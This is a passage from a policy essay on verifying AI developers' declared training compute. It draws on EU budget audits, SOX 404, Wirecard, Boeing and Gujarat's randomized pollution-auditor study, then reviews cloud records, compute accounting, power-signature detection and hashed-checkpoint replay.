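The Commission's error estimates are much lower than the Court's. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission estimated the residual error rate in shared management at 1.9% for the 2020–2021 accounts, or at most 2.7% if further risks under investigation proved real. The Court's estimate for cohesion, largely from the same accounting year, was 6.7%. The Commission also expected only 1.3% of spending for the whole 2014–2020 period to be irregular once it had closed the programmes and made every correction. The Court's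 audit team replied that this figure rested on several estimates and on corrections still to be made.

Part of the difference is timing. The Commission distinguishes the risk at payment, which covers the errors left after the checks made before payment, from the risk at closure, which is lower because it subtracts the corrections the Commission expects to make later. In its 2026 report, the Commission argues that the risk at closure better represents the real risk, because the EU can recover money for years. It accepts that the risk at payment is closer in concept to the Court's estimate. Even so, the two institutions' figures for 2022–2024 differed most for cohesion.

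The Commission and the Court also define error differently. The Commission counts an error only if it can lead to a financial correction, which requires an irregularity "resulting from an act or omission by an economic operator". The Court counts any payment for which a condition was not fully met. If a ministry made the mistake and the town did everything it was told to do, the Court may find an error where the Commission has nothing to correct. Both definitions have merit, since the Commission needs to know what it can legally recover and the European Parliament needs to know what went wrong before it votes on discharge.

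The Commission and the Court disagree less than their headline figures suggest. Of the 124 errors that the Court quantified between 2017 and 2021, the Commission accepted the findings on 119, though for 32 of those it saw no sound legal basis for a correction or no need for one. In the three years when the Commission contested some of the Court's errors or their size, the Court's estimate stayed above 2% even without the contested errors. The Commission's own maximum estimate for cohesion was also above 2% in every year from 2018 to 2022. Both institutions therefore agree that there was too much error. The exact amount is less certain. The Court's estimate is probably more accurate for spending at the time it was accepted, because the Court works from a random sample, while the Commission starts from rates that national auditors have reported.

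Compute reports would lead to the same kind of argument almost immediately, because the rules on what counts are still loose. An auditor should report separately the operations that a developer failed to record and those it recorded but left out under a debatable reading of the guidelines. Otherwise, two auditors could report errors of 1% and 15% for the same company and both be right by their own definitions.

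The Commission's best argument is that checking everything again would be expensive. Murphy (2025), in *Presentation of the ECA's 2024 annual report*, told the European Parliament that the annual report takes up half of the Court's resources. The Commission's 162 compliance audits were about one for every ten packages it received. Helga Berger, the member of the Court responsible for the review, told The Brussels Times that the control system was not fit for purpose, but the article suggests moving staff from desk reviews to compliance audits while still relying on national auditors. That seems right for a system with hundreds of programmes. The cost argument is much weaker for compute because there are so few developers to check.

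### Independence from the national government

The Clingendael Institute, a Dutch think tank for international affairs, has criticised the national auditors' lack of independence and proposed that they audit one another.

Audit authorities are in an awkward position, since an auditor who finds a large error may cost their own country money. An Austrian auditor would have no such reason to go easy on a Portuguese programme. The Court's evidence is consistent with this criticism but does not prove it, because weak files and untested declarations could come from an auditor who preferred not to find errors or from one who was short of time. Using auditors from other countries, as proposed, would help more in the first case. If Austrian auditors used the same checklist and accepted the same declarations, they would miss the same participants with jobs.

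Auditors can also become lenient if they expect the body they are auditing to audit them later. The Commission could reduce this risk by assigning the auditors itself so that no two bodies audit each other. AI developers could hardly open their logs to competitors, but the firms that audit them could review one another's work under the same arrangement.

### Errors and fraud

European Interest's *Commission pledges more alignment with auditors on EU budget checks* explains that an error usually means that spending did not fully comply with the rules, so an error rate of 6.6% does not mean that somebody stole 6.6% of the money. The town that never ran a tender may still have a good road at a fair price. Of the 171 quantified errors, the Court identified 16 (9%) as deliberate non-compliance. Carelessness by beneficiaries explained another 19%, and most of the rest came from poor administration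 or misunderstood rules.

Deliberate breaches may be more common than the EU's checks show. The Court does not design its tests to find fraud and has no mandate to investigate it, so it passes its suspicions to the EU's anti-fraud office or public prosecutor. Member states link irregularities worth just under 0.5% of 2014–2020 cohesion payments to fraud, but the Court has found that managing authorities under-report fraud. About 35% of the audit authorities' checklists the Court examined for 2022 did not explicitly address the risk of fraud or record how the auditors had dealt with it.

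Honest mistakes are probably the most common kind of error in compute records too, and a good controls audit would reduce them. They are also the easiest to find, because an engineer who mislabels a job by accident has no reason to alter the log that shows what the job did. An auditor who finds twenty such mistakes and no sign of concealment has learned something about how carefully the company keeps records, but little about whether it is hiding anything.

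### Repeating a few checks on compute

The AI Office could quickly test whether a developer's second checker catches mistakes by re-performing some of its checks. Suppose the checker has approved all 100 jobs it examined, but 15% contain mistakes, the same proportion as the Court found in its sample of EU transactions. If the Office picks eight of those jobs at random and repeats the checks from the raw logs, it has about a 73% chance of finding at least one mistake. With 20 jobs, the chance is about 96%. A desk review of the checker's file could easily find none, because the file records every job as correct.

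Small tests are less useful for judging a checker who is fairly good. If 2% of the jobs a checker approved contain mistakes, repeating 20 of the checks will find a mistake only about a third of the time, so a clean result would not distinguish this checker from a perfect one. The Court had a similar problem with individual member states, and could compare them only by combining six years of results. The AI Office could combine results across a checker's clients as well as across years, if it used the same tests each time and kept a record of failures.

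## What happens when the audited company holds the evidence

Repeating a check from the raw logs works only if the logs are accurate. An EU auditor who doubts a town's invoice can compare it with the contractor's copy, but a developer often has the only copy of its logs and job labels. Even if these records all agree, they could be false, because a careful developer could falsify them consistently.

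Financial auditors have faced this problem for decades, because a company's managers prepare the accounts and also run the systems that produce them. Auditing standards, and some audit failures, give a fairly good idea of how useful a controls audit of compute records would be.

### Mistakes a controls audit can find

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires listed companies to assess their own controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, an outside auditor also gives an opinion on the controls. The auditor follows *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises these auditors. Under this standard, a control has a deficiency in design if it would fail even when everyone followed it. It has a deficiency in operation if the design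 is sound but staff don't follow it, or if the person doing the check lacks the necessary skill or authority.

An auditor could easily find both at a careless AI developer without outside evidence. The scheduler might log every job it runs, but engineers might also be able to start jobs directly on a reserved group of chips that nothing logs. The auditor can discover this by watching an engineer start one. Or the recording team might have to review every changed label, and the timestamps might show that a junior employee approved 200 of them in ten minutes.

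The most serious finding is a material weakness, which means there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a material misstatement. A company with a material weakness fails the audit even if its accounts are correct. A compute auditor could likewise fail a developer whose totals are correct only because one conscientious engineer keeps a private spreadsheet. Finding no errors in the accounts does not show that a control works, so auditors have to test the control itself.

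The best-known regime for auditing a company's controls, the PCAOB's, also requires auditors to test the figures directly, however good the controls look.

### What managers can do to the records

A controls audit is much weaker when the people in charge want the figure to be wrong. *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), the IAASB's international standard on fraud in financial audits, warns that auditors are more likely to miss fraud by managers than by other employees, because managers can often alter records or override controls. The standard applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

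Suppose three people have to approve any decision to leave a job out of a model's total, and each would notice a wrong decision 80% of the time. If they work independently, a mistake gets past all three only 0.8% of the time. An auditor who tests this control will correctly conclude that it works very well. But if the research director tells all three to approve leaving out a particular job, the job will be left out, and the file will contain the usual three signatures.

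The IAASB lists exploiting weak controls over event logs as one technique available to managers, who could, for example, use shared accounts to conceal who did what. Most compute records are event logs. If twenty administrators share one account, any of them could change the number of chips recorded for a job, and the auditor could not tell who did it.

Collusion makes this worse because it can make false evidence look persuasive. Auditors gain confidence when separate people give them the same answer, but the researcher, the recording team and the finance department may have agreed on that answer beforehand. The standard also mentions deliberate failure to record transactions. Somebody at a developer might switch off logging on a group of chips before a run. That would leave auditors without the contradictions that might expose a forged log, such as a chip that worked on two jobs at once.

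Auditors also find it hard to tell fraud from error in an estimate. A developer that claims 33% utilisation when the true figure is 40% might be cheating or have a faulty counter. Auditors therefore have to compare a company's past estimates with what later happened. This would work well for the forecasts that developers make before training. If high and low errors are equally likely, the chance that a developer's last six forecasts were all too low by luck is 1.6%. The auditor still wouldn't know whether the cause was dishonesty or a bad forecasting method, but would know not to trust the next one.

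Under the standard, auditors must assume that managers at any company might override controls, however honest they seem. Auditors have to vary their tests unpredictably and look for evidence that they have all the accounting entries. They may also treat a small misstatement as material because of who made it and why. One of the IAASB's examples is a public body that misreports its expenses to avoid breaching a legal limit. Similarly, a manager might trim a model's total from 1.01 × 10^25 to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a change of only 2%, to keep it below the legal threshold of 10^25.

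### Clean reports from companies with weak controls

Audits under section 404 seem to do some good. Smaller listed companies are exempt from the outside audit of their controls, and the US Government Accountability Office found in 2013 that exempt companies generally had to correct their published accounts more often than others. Small companies differ in other ways, so the exemption may explain only part of the gap. Ge, Koester and McVay estimated in 2017 that the exemption had saved companies about $388 million in audit fees but cost them about $719 million in earnings, because they left weaknesses in their controls unfixed.

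The audits have done much worse as a warning system. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later corrected, or restated, their accounts and were known to have had weak controls at the time of the original misstatement. Only 32.4% had disclosed a material weakness in their reports for that period, and the share fell over time. The rest had reported that their controls were effective, usually with their auditors' agreement.

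Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies have seriously weak controls. If audits reveal 32 of the 100, as this rate implies, and never raise a false alarm, 968 companies get a clean report and 68 of those have weak controls. A clean report therefore lowers the chance that a company has weak controls only from 10% to 7%, which is not much information for the price of an audit.

The true rate is probably somewhat better. Rice and Weber could study only companies that restated, so they would have missed those that found a weakness and fixed it before it did harm. Still, their results suggest that incentives affected what companies reported. Companies were less likely to disclose a weakness if they needed to raise money or paid their auditor more for other services. They were more likely to do so if they had recently changed auditors or managers, or if the auditor put in more effort.

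Companies that disclosed weaknesses also seem to have fared worse than those that kept quiet. Rice and Weber later worked with Biyu Wu on a study of 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Of these, 134 had reported material weaknesses beforehand, according to Global Compliance News (2015). The American Accounting Association says the researchers found no evidence that anyone enforced section 404 against companies that hadn't reported their weaknesses, and that penalties were more likely for companies that had. One explanation is that managers who have disclosed a weakness can't later claim they didn't know about it. The AI Office should avoid creating the same incentive. If a developer reports that its logging failed for a week and is fined, while a competitor with the same problem says nothing and gets a clean report, neither will report its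 failures the next year.

### False confirmations at Wirecard

Auditors who doubt a company's records usually ask an outsider to confirm them, but a dishonest company can interfere with the confirmation too. In June 2020, the South China Morning Post's *German payments firm Wirecard shares plunge as auditor finds US$2.1 billion missing* reported that Wirecard had claimed to have €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet, in trust accounts in Asia. Its auditor, EY, had approved its financial statements for years.

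From 2016 to 2018, Wirecard's auditor, EY, reportedly did not check with OCBC, the Singapore bank where the company's cash was supposed to be. According to PYMNTS, EY relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from a trustee who supposedly held the cash for Wirecard. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had such an account there (Fortune, 2020).

The trustee had almost exposed the scheme in March 2016, because people in Singapore, Dubai and Munich had failed to coordinate. Wirecard managers scrambled for an explanation, and the trustee then confirmed to EY that he did have the cash (The Irish Times, 2023). This gave EY the statement from outside the company that auditors want, but it came from someone the company had chosen. According to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*, a special investigator for the German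 parliament later criticised EY for relying on executives' verbal assurances on key questions.

EY eventually exposed the false balances with a simple test. After Wirecard said it had moved the money to the Philippines, EY asked it to transfer €440 million in four payments to prove that the accounts existed. According to an EY partner's account in The National, the payments were repeatedly delayed until managers at the Philippine banks admitted that the certificates EY had seen were fake.

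EY has called the Wirecard case an elaborate fraud involving many parties around the world. Germany's audit regulator still fined the firm €500,000 and banned it from certain new audits for two years, RTÉ reported. The verdict in the criminal trial of Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, is due on 14 January, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026). Braun denies wrongdoing, but in September 2026 the judges called his claim to be a victim of the fraud baseless, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026).

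A compute auditor should therefore get a cloud bill directly from the cloud company, using contact details that the developer didn't supply, because a PDF that the developer forwards is not outside evidence. The auditor could also adapt the test transfer to chips by asking a developer to run a known job on 10,000 chips that it claims to have. No similar test works for a hidden training run, because a developer that under-reports only has to leave the run out of its report, while Wirecard had to produce money that didn't exist.

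### Delegated certification at Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated some of its certification work to employees of aircraft manufacturers. At Boeing, these employees approved parts of a design on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing paid their salaries. Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

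Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development. In a January 2021 settlement with prosecutors, it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about this change, though a jury later acquitted the only one charged. A House committee that investigated the accidents reported in September 2020 that some employees acting for the FAA had known of safety concerns and had not passed them on. The committee also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of such employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

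This was a different failure from Wirecard's. The FAA had the right to see Boeing's files, and the important facts were in them, but its staff didn't know what to ask for. The AI Office could have the same difficulty with a developer's logs. It would help if developers had to report important changes unprompted, such as a doubling of a model's planned compute halfway through training.

Giving a developer's recording team an official title would probably not make it independent if the research director still decided its members' promotions. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each person who acts on its behalf at a manufacturer, which gives the agency some say over who does the checking but not over who pays them.

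Flying did become extremely safe during the decades when the FAA relied on delegation. But serious failures in aviation tend to be discovered, because aircraft crash and investigators find out why, whereas an understated compute figure could go unnoticed forever.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually good evidence on what happens when the audited company no longer hires its auditor. Since 1996, the state has made heavily polluting plants hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for a false report, and no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors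 were presumably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement at 473 plants over two years. A random 233 of them came under new rules, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
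- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

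Late in the second year, the engineers also made back-checks at some of the plants that hired their own auditors. The table gives the share of readings for one pollutant, fine particles from boiler chimneys, that were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| Plants | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Back-check readings just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
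| Had an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Where plants hired their own auditors, those auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for these particles, but the back-checks showed that 59% did.

Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. Under the new rules, that share fell by about 80%. The share of actual violations that auditors missed fell from about 65% to about 14%. If audits missed only 14% of weak control systems in the earlier example of 1,000 companies, a company with a clean report would have a 1.5% chance of having weak controls, instead of 7%.

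Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants where they had been assigned, so better auditors don't explain the improvement. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out how much they were polluting. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests the pay mattered, but that comparison was not randomized. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

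Back-checks would be the hardest part to copy for compute. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again a week later, but a finished training run leaves only records. Back-checkers would have to take their own readings during the run or rely on the same logs the first auditor used, which could be false.

The new rules also had no noticeable effect on how many plants submitted an audit report. In both years, 70% of the plants with assigned auditors submitted one, compared with 74% of the other plants in the first year and 64% in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant. A regulator that assigned auditors to AI developers should therefore expect more accurate reports on the models developers declare, but not necessarily more declarations.

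### Reputation and employees who could speak out

A leading AI company might object that it is very different from a textile plant in Gujarat because it has a valuable reputation and hundreds of employees who could expose a false report.

Reputation is a weak safeguard here. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, notes in a review that Wirecard was in the DAX 30, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. Boeing had been known for reliable aircraft for generations. A company with a good reputation has more to lose from being caught, but that deters it only if it expects to be caught.

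The point about employees is stronger, because it is hard to train a very large model without many people knowing. If 50 people know that a report is false and each has a 2% chance of speaking out, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. If only five know, it is about 10%. But far fewer people may know that a report is false than know about the training run. Engineers know which jobs they ran, but they may never see the total that the legal department sends to Brussels. A regulator could change this with little effort by requiring developers to show everyone who worked on the model the declared total and the list of jobs left out of it.

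Employees also need legal protection. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. An employer may not dismiss, demote or otherwise punish someone for reporting a breach. If it takes action against a whistleblower, it has to prove that it had another reason. The directive also covers contractors and former employees, and protects people who turn out to be wrong if they had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported. Protecting mistaken reports matters for compute because an engineer who sees an undeclared training run can't easily tell whether the company had to declare it. The AI Office has also had a channel for anonymous reports since November 2025.

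California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. Its whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees are protected if they report a breach of that law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel and keep anyone who uses it informed of progress. The people most likely to notice a missing training run work on the chip cluster or in finance. They would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers breaches of state and federal rules.

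This may leave an engineer in San Francisco unprotected if she tells the AI Office that her employer has sent it a false figure. The breach is of European law, and neither of the two California laws clearly covers a report to a European authority. It is also doubtful that she could enforce the EU directive against an American employer under a Californian contract. Many of the people who know most about the largest training runs are in her position.

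Someone also has to act on what whistleblowers report. A former Wirecard lawyer gave internal documents to the Financial Times, which began publishing allegations in early 2019. Germany's financial regulator responded by temporarily banning investors from betting against Wirecard's shares, and the company survived for another sixteen months. Under the IAASB's standard, financial auditors must treat an allegation of fraud as suspected fraud as soon as they hear of it, and compute auditors should have the same duty.

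### Conditions for an informative audit

If the worry is carelessness, a controls audit of compute records is worth having under almost any arrangement. To be informative about deliberate under-reporting, it has to meet some further conditions:

1. **The developer neither chooses nor pays the auditor.** Someone else should assign the auditor at a fee that covers the work. An accreditation scheme alone isn't enough, since Gujarat had one.
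2. **The records exist before anyone has a reason to change them.** Logging has to start before the run does. If the developer also deposits a digital fingerprint of its logs with the auditor every day, the auditor can detect later changes, though not entries that were false from the start.
3. **Some of the evidence comes directly from outsiders.** The auditor has to contact them without going through the developer, and they should not depend on the developer in the way that Wirecard's trustee depended on Wirecard.
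4. **Someone repeats a random share of the auditor's checks without warning.** An auditor whose results don't match should lose money or future work.
5. **The auditor can refuse to give an opinion.** If a developer withholds the logs for part of its cluster, the auditor should not approve the rest and mention the gap in a footnote.

The third condition is the hardest to do without. Even a well-paid, randomly assigned auditor with excellent logs is still relying on the company's own account. The auditor should give separate opinions on whether the declared figures are accurate and whether the list of training runs is complete. If a developer trains in its own data centres, the auditor may have to report that nobody outside the company can tell whether the list is complete.

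## Evidence on compute use from outside the developer's records

Chip makers have records of how many chips they sold, cloud companies have records of who rented them, and electricity suppliers have records of how much power each site drew. These records mostly show how much compute a developer could have used. Researchers are working on instruments and mathematical proofs that might show what the developer did with its chips.

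### Checking a declared figure

Of the checks that Erben and colleagues suggest, comparing several estimates of the compute used in the same training run requires the fewest resources. They want developers to provide two estimates, one based on the model and one based on the chips, and the regulator could make a third from energy use. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request the necessary documents.

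Suppose a developer reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a training run, and the H100s it used consumed 5.9 gigawatt-hours. At 0.7 kilowatts per chip, that is about 8.4 million chip-hours. The reported total is consistent with this if utilisation was 27%, which is within the usual range of 20% to 60%. But if utilisation was 40%, the run took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and was above the EU's threshold. An auditor could therefore use the energy figure to detect a developer that had left out most of its chips, but not one that had understated its total by a third.

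Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a developer's figures does not detect fraud. The developer supplies all the figures, so it can make them agree. To verify compute use directly, the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold between estimates as evidence of non-compliance. This test is very loose for a model near the threshold, where a regulator should ask about much smaller gaps.

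A regulator can also estimate compute from a model's performance. Language models get better at predicting text fairly predictably as developers use more compute, so a high benchmark score suggests a large training run. If a developer declares 3 × 10^24 FLOP and its model performs like others trained with 10^26, the regulator should find out why. This check needs no secret information, which makes it useful for spot checks on models declared well below the threshold. However, the developer may have an innocent explanation, such as a better training method or a larger teacher model whose own training doesn't count. The regulator also can't use this check on a model it has never seen.

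### What cloud companies know

Cloud companies already collect detailed data on their customers' computing to bill them and keep services running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that these data cover the main indicators a regulator would need. If a customer had tens of thousands of AI chips with fast connections between them for several weeks, it probably trained a large model.

Erben and colleagues point out that rental records give only an upper limit on the size of a training run. But this limit is enough to rule out many companies. A customer that rented 500 H100s for a year and trained with 16-bit numbers could have reached only about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, even at 60% utilisation.

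A customer may also rent compute from several cloud companies. If it splits 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP equally among three, each sees only 4 × 10^24. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report each customer's total compute twice a year to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, or to accredited auditors. The companies would probably also need a shared platform to add up each customer's use.

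Adding up the totals works only if cloud companies know who their customers are. Banks must identify the people behind an account to prevent money laundering, and Erben and colleagues discuss a similar rule for identifying customers who rent a large amount of compute. The cloud company would record each customer's ultimate owner, so that a regulator could connect three subsidiaries with the same parent. The revoked American executive order included a basic version of this rule for foreign customers.

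Cloud data are much weaker evidence when the developer owns its data centres or belongs to the same group as the cloud company. Google's records of training its Gemini models, for instance, would not be independent even if they were accurate.

Europe also has a jurisdiction problem, because about 75% of data centres are elsewhere. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud companies for records as proof of compliance. This could start quickly and would help honest developers, provided the cloud company sent the records straight to the AI Office. A developer with something to hide would not ask, but declining would give the Office a reason to look more closely.

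### Counting clusters and chips

A regulator could look for undeclared compute by keeping a map of large clusters and their owners. Companies announce some of their purchases, as Meta did with 350,000 H100s. Regulators could also require owners to report large clusters and chip sellers to report large sales. Satellite images and heat measurements might reveal other clusters, but Erben and colleagues would reserve such intrusive monitoring as a last resort for companies already suspected of persistent fraud.

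The reporting limit for clusters has to fit the compute threshold for models. The American order covered clusters with a peak above 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster that size passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about three days. The 16,384 H100s in the earlier examples would be well below the American limit but can train a model above the EU's threshold in three weeks.

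*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends focusing on chips instead of buildings. Developers can split a training run among several sites, whereas chips are easier to track from the factory because few companies make them. Inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. The visits require permission but no new technology.

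### Compute accounting

Once a regulator knows how many chips a developer has, it can start compute accounting, in which the developer has to show that too little unexplained time remains for a violation. It works like this:

1. Count the chips the developer owns or rents, using records from suppliers and cloud companies.
2. Calculate how much compute they could have delivered in the period.
3. Subtract the declared uses, after checking them.
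4. Compare the remainder with the compute threshold.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, which is slightly more than an H100. At 40% utilisation over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they could deliver:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The developer might account for the 9 million chip-days as follows:

| Declared use | Chip-days | Compute at 40% utilisation |
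|---|---|---|
| Training a declared model | 3,500,000 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Serving users | 2,700,000 | 9.3 × 10^25 |
| Experiments | 1,600,000 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| Repairs and idle time | 1,020,000 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| Unexplained | 180,000 | 6.2 × 10^24 |

The unexplained time is 2% of the total. At 40% utilisation, it is not enough for a training run above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. But a developer that trained twice as fast by using 8-bit numbers could have performed 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in the same time. The auditor should therefore assume the fastest realistic training when calculating how much computation the unexplained time allows, even if the developer's declared work is slower.

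With a million chips, the total is 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP, and 2% of it is 6.2 × 10^25, about six times the threshold of 10^25. On these assumptions, 2% is enough for a training run above the threshold once a developer has more than about 160,000 chips. A developer with a million chips would have to explain about 99.7% of the chips' time to bring the remainder below the threshold. Auditors therefore can't simply apply the EU's 2% tolerance for errors in spending to compute.

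A fixed amount of compute would be a better tolerance than a percentage, and it would have to apply to unexplained compute accumulated over time. If 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP is unexplained in each of two quarters, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a single training run could have spanned both quarters. As with unchecked jobs, the tolerance also has to be lower if the developer has declared a model just under the threshold.

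### How accurately an auditor can account for compute

The calculation is simple, but an outsider can't easily tell how hard a chip was working. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the task, hardware and software.

In the example, the declared training run took 3.5 million chip-days at 40% utilisation. An auditor who thinks a competent developer would have achieved 50% would expect the run to take only 2.8 million chip-days. At 40% utilisation, the other 700,000 chip-days could have delivered 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the threshold. The whole discrepancy comes from a ten-percentage-point difference in utilisation, and it could mean either that the developer hid a training run or that the declared run was slow.

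Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do the accounting. The auditor can assume the developer ran its declared work efficiently, as in this example. The auditor can also estimate the number of operations from physical measurements such as power use, or check that the measurements match the pattern expected from each declared job. To avoid false alarms, Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best utilisation the developer could achieve in practice and, if necessary, giving it technical help to reach that level. A leading AI company is unlikely to need a regulator's help, but it could explain a slow run with maintenance records and readings from the chips' counters.

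A developer that wants to hide training also has a reason to exaggerate how much time its chips spent serving users. Customers' payments provide a rough check on that figure. If its model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, then 2.7 million chip-days at 10% utilisation are enough to process about 120 trillion tokens. If customers paid for only 60 trillion, the developer has to explain the rest. It may have had many free users or kept chips ready for busy hours, but it should have records of both.

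### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues combine compute accounting with other methods in a system of six largely independent layers. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence services.

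Each layer would have to check whether the declared uses are accurate and follow the rules, whether the known data centres were used for anything else, and whether there are any undeclared data centres. A developer that wants to cheat will do so where the regulator is least likely to catch it. If the regulator would catch 95% of false figures for declared models but only 10% of hidden training runs, the practical detection rate is about 10%, and better audits of declared models won't raise it.

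The six layers are for agreements between rival states, which might have excellent hackers and could order whole industries to cooperate in a deception. An AI company is a less formidable opponent, so a domestic regulator may not need some of the expensive precautions. Scher and Thiergart argue that more access, such as physical inspections, can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

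### Measuring power

Power use is attractive evidence because checking it doesn't require opening the developer's files. But high power use alone doesn't show that the chips were training AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that climate simulations also use a lot of power. The paper also found, in April 2026, that nobody had systematically tested whether methods of classifying chip activity could withstand deliberate evasion. Two papers have since done such tests for power measurements.

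Training repeats the same cycle of calculations many times, so power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated readings for a whole data centre. When the operator didn't try to hide training, their method detected at least 96% of runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. The method needs only two power readings a second. One of the eight forms of evasion they tried worked for short periods. At its strongest, it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day's readings still exposed at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale tests, training with this evasion took roughly two to three and a half times as much compute to reach the same result.

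*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports an experiment on real hardware in which researchers put a sensor around a chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, answering queries or training. A program that had learned only the permitted patterns, idling and answering queries, flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including disguised training. In continuous use, it caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

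One false alarm in 8.8 hours is very good for one chip, but at the same rate 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A regulator would therefore have to look for patterns across many chips. The test also depends on a reference recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator trains a model while the researchers are making the recording, the program can learn to treat training as normal and then miss it without warning, so the auditor should control the recording.

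These methods suit a data centre that the developer says it uses only to serve users. They are less useful where the developer has declared some training, because the auditor already expects to see it. They also don't measure FLOP. Treating everything except training as permitted is wrong under the EU's rules, because generating private training data counts towards a model's total, even though it uses chips in much the same way as answering customers does.

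### Records that the developer commits to in advance

An auditor can check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer first has to give the auditor a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each record. The hash exposes later changes to the record without revealing its contents.

The developer saves the model's parameters at regular intervals and sends the auditor hashes of each saved version and of the data used in between. The auditor later picks some intervals at random, obtains the saved parameters and data for each from the developer, and repeats the training to see whether it produces the next saved version. If each saved version leads to the next, from random starting parameters to the finished model, the developer can't shorten the declared run by leaving out part of the middle.

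Repeating a sample of intervals takes much less compute when the intervals are short. Suppose a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is divided into 10,000 equal intervals. Repeating 300 of them takes 3% of the original compute and gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false interval if 1% of them are false. With only 1,000 intervals, repeating 300 would take 30%.

The test requires chips to repeat the work on and a secure place to keep them. Baker and colleagues propose a small cluster that the auditor operates while the developer controls what information leaves. They warn that someone might fabricate records that pass the test, and that nobody has a complete defence against this yet. Even if the developer is honest, repeating the work can give slightly different results, because chips don't always add numbers in the same order. The auditor has to either control these differences or know how large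 they normally are.

Even a perfect repetition of the training run doesn't show where the training data came from. If the developer used 3 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private data, the auditor could repeat the whole run successfully without counting any of that compute. The auditor would still have to trace the data to its source.

### Monitoring the network

Network monitoring could show whether the developer left any work out of its declaration. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing devices on the connection between a data centre and the outside world to hash and timestamp everything that enters or leaves. When the auditor asks about a particular period, the developer would have to show that its declared work explains the traffic.

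Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a fuller version of this system. The developer would keep the original traffic, and only hashes of it would leave the data centre. The auditor would challenge random samples of the traffic, and a separate group of computers on the site would then repeat the declared work and report whether it matched. Computers that the developer trusts and computers that the auditor trusts would both do the calculation, and nothing would be released until they agreed.

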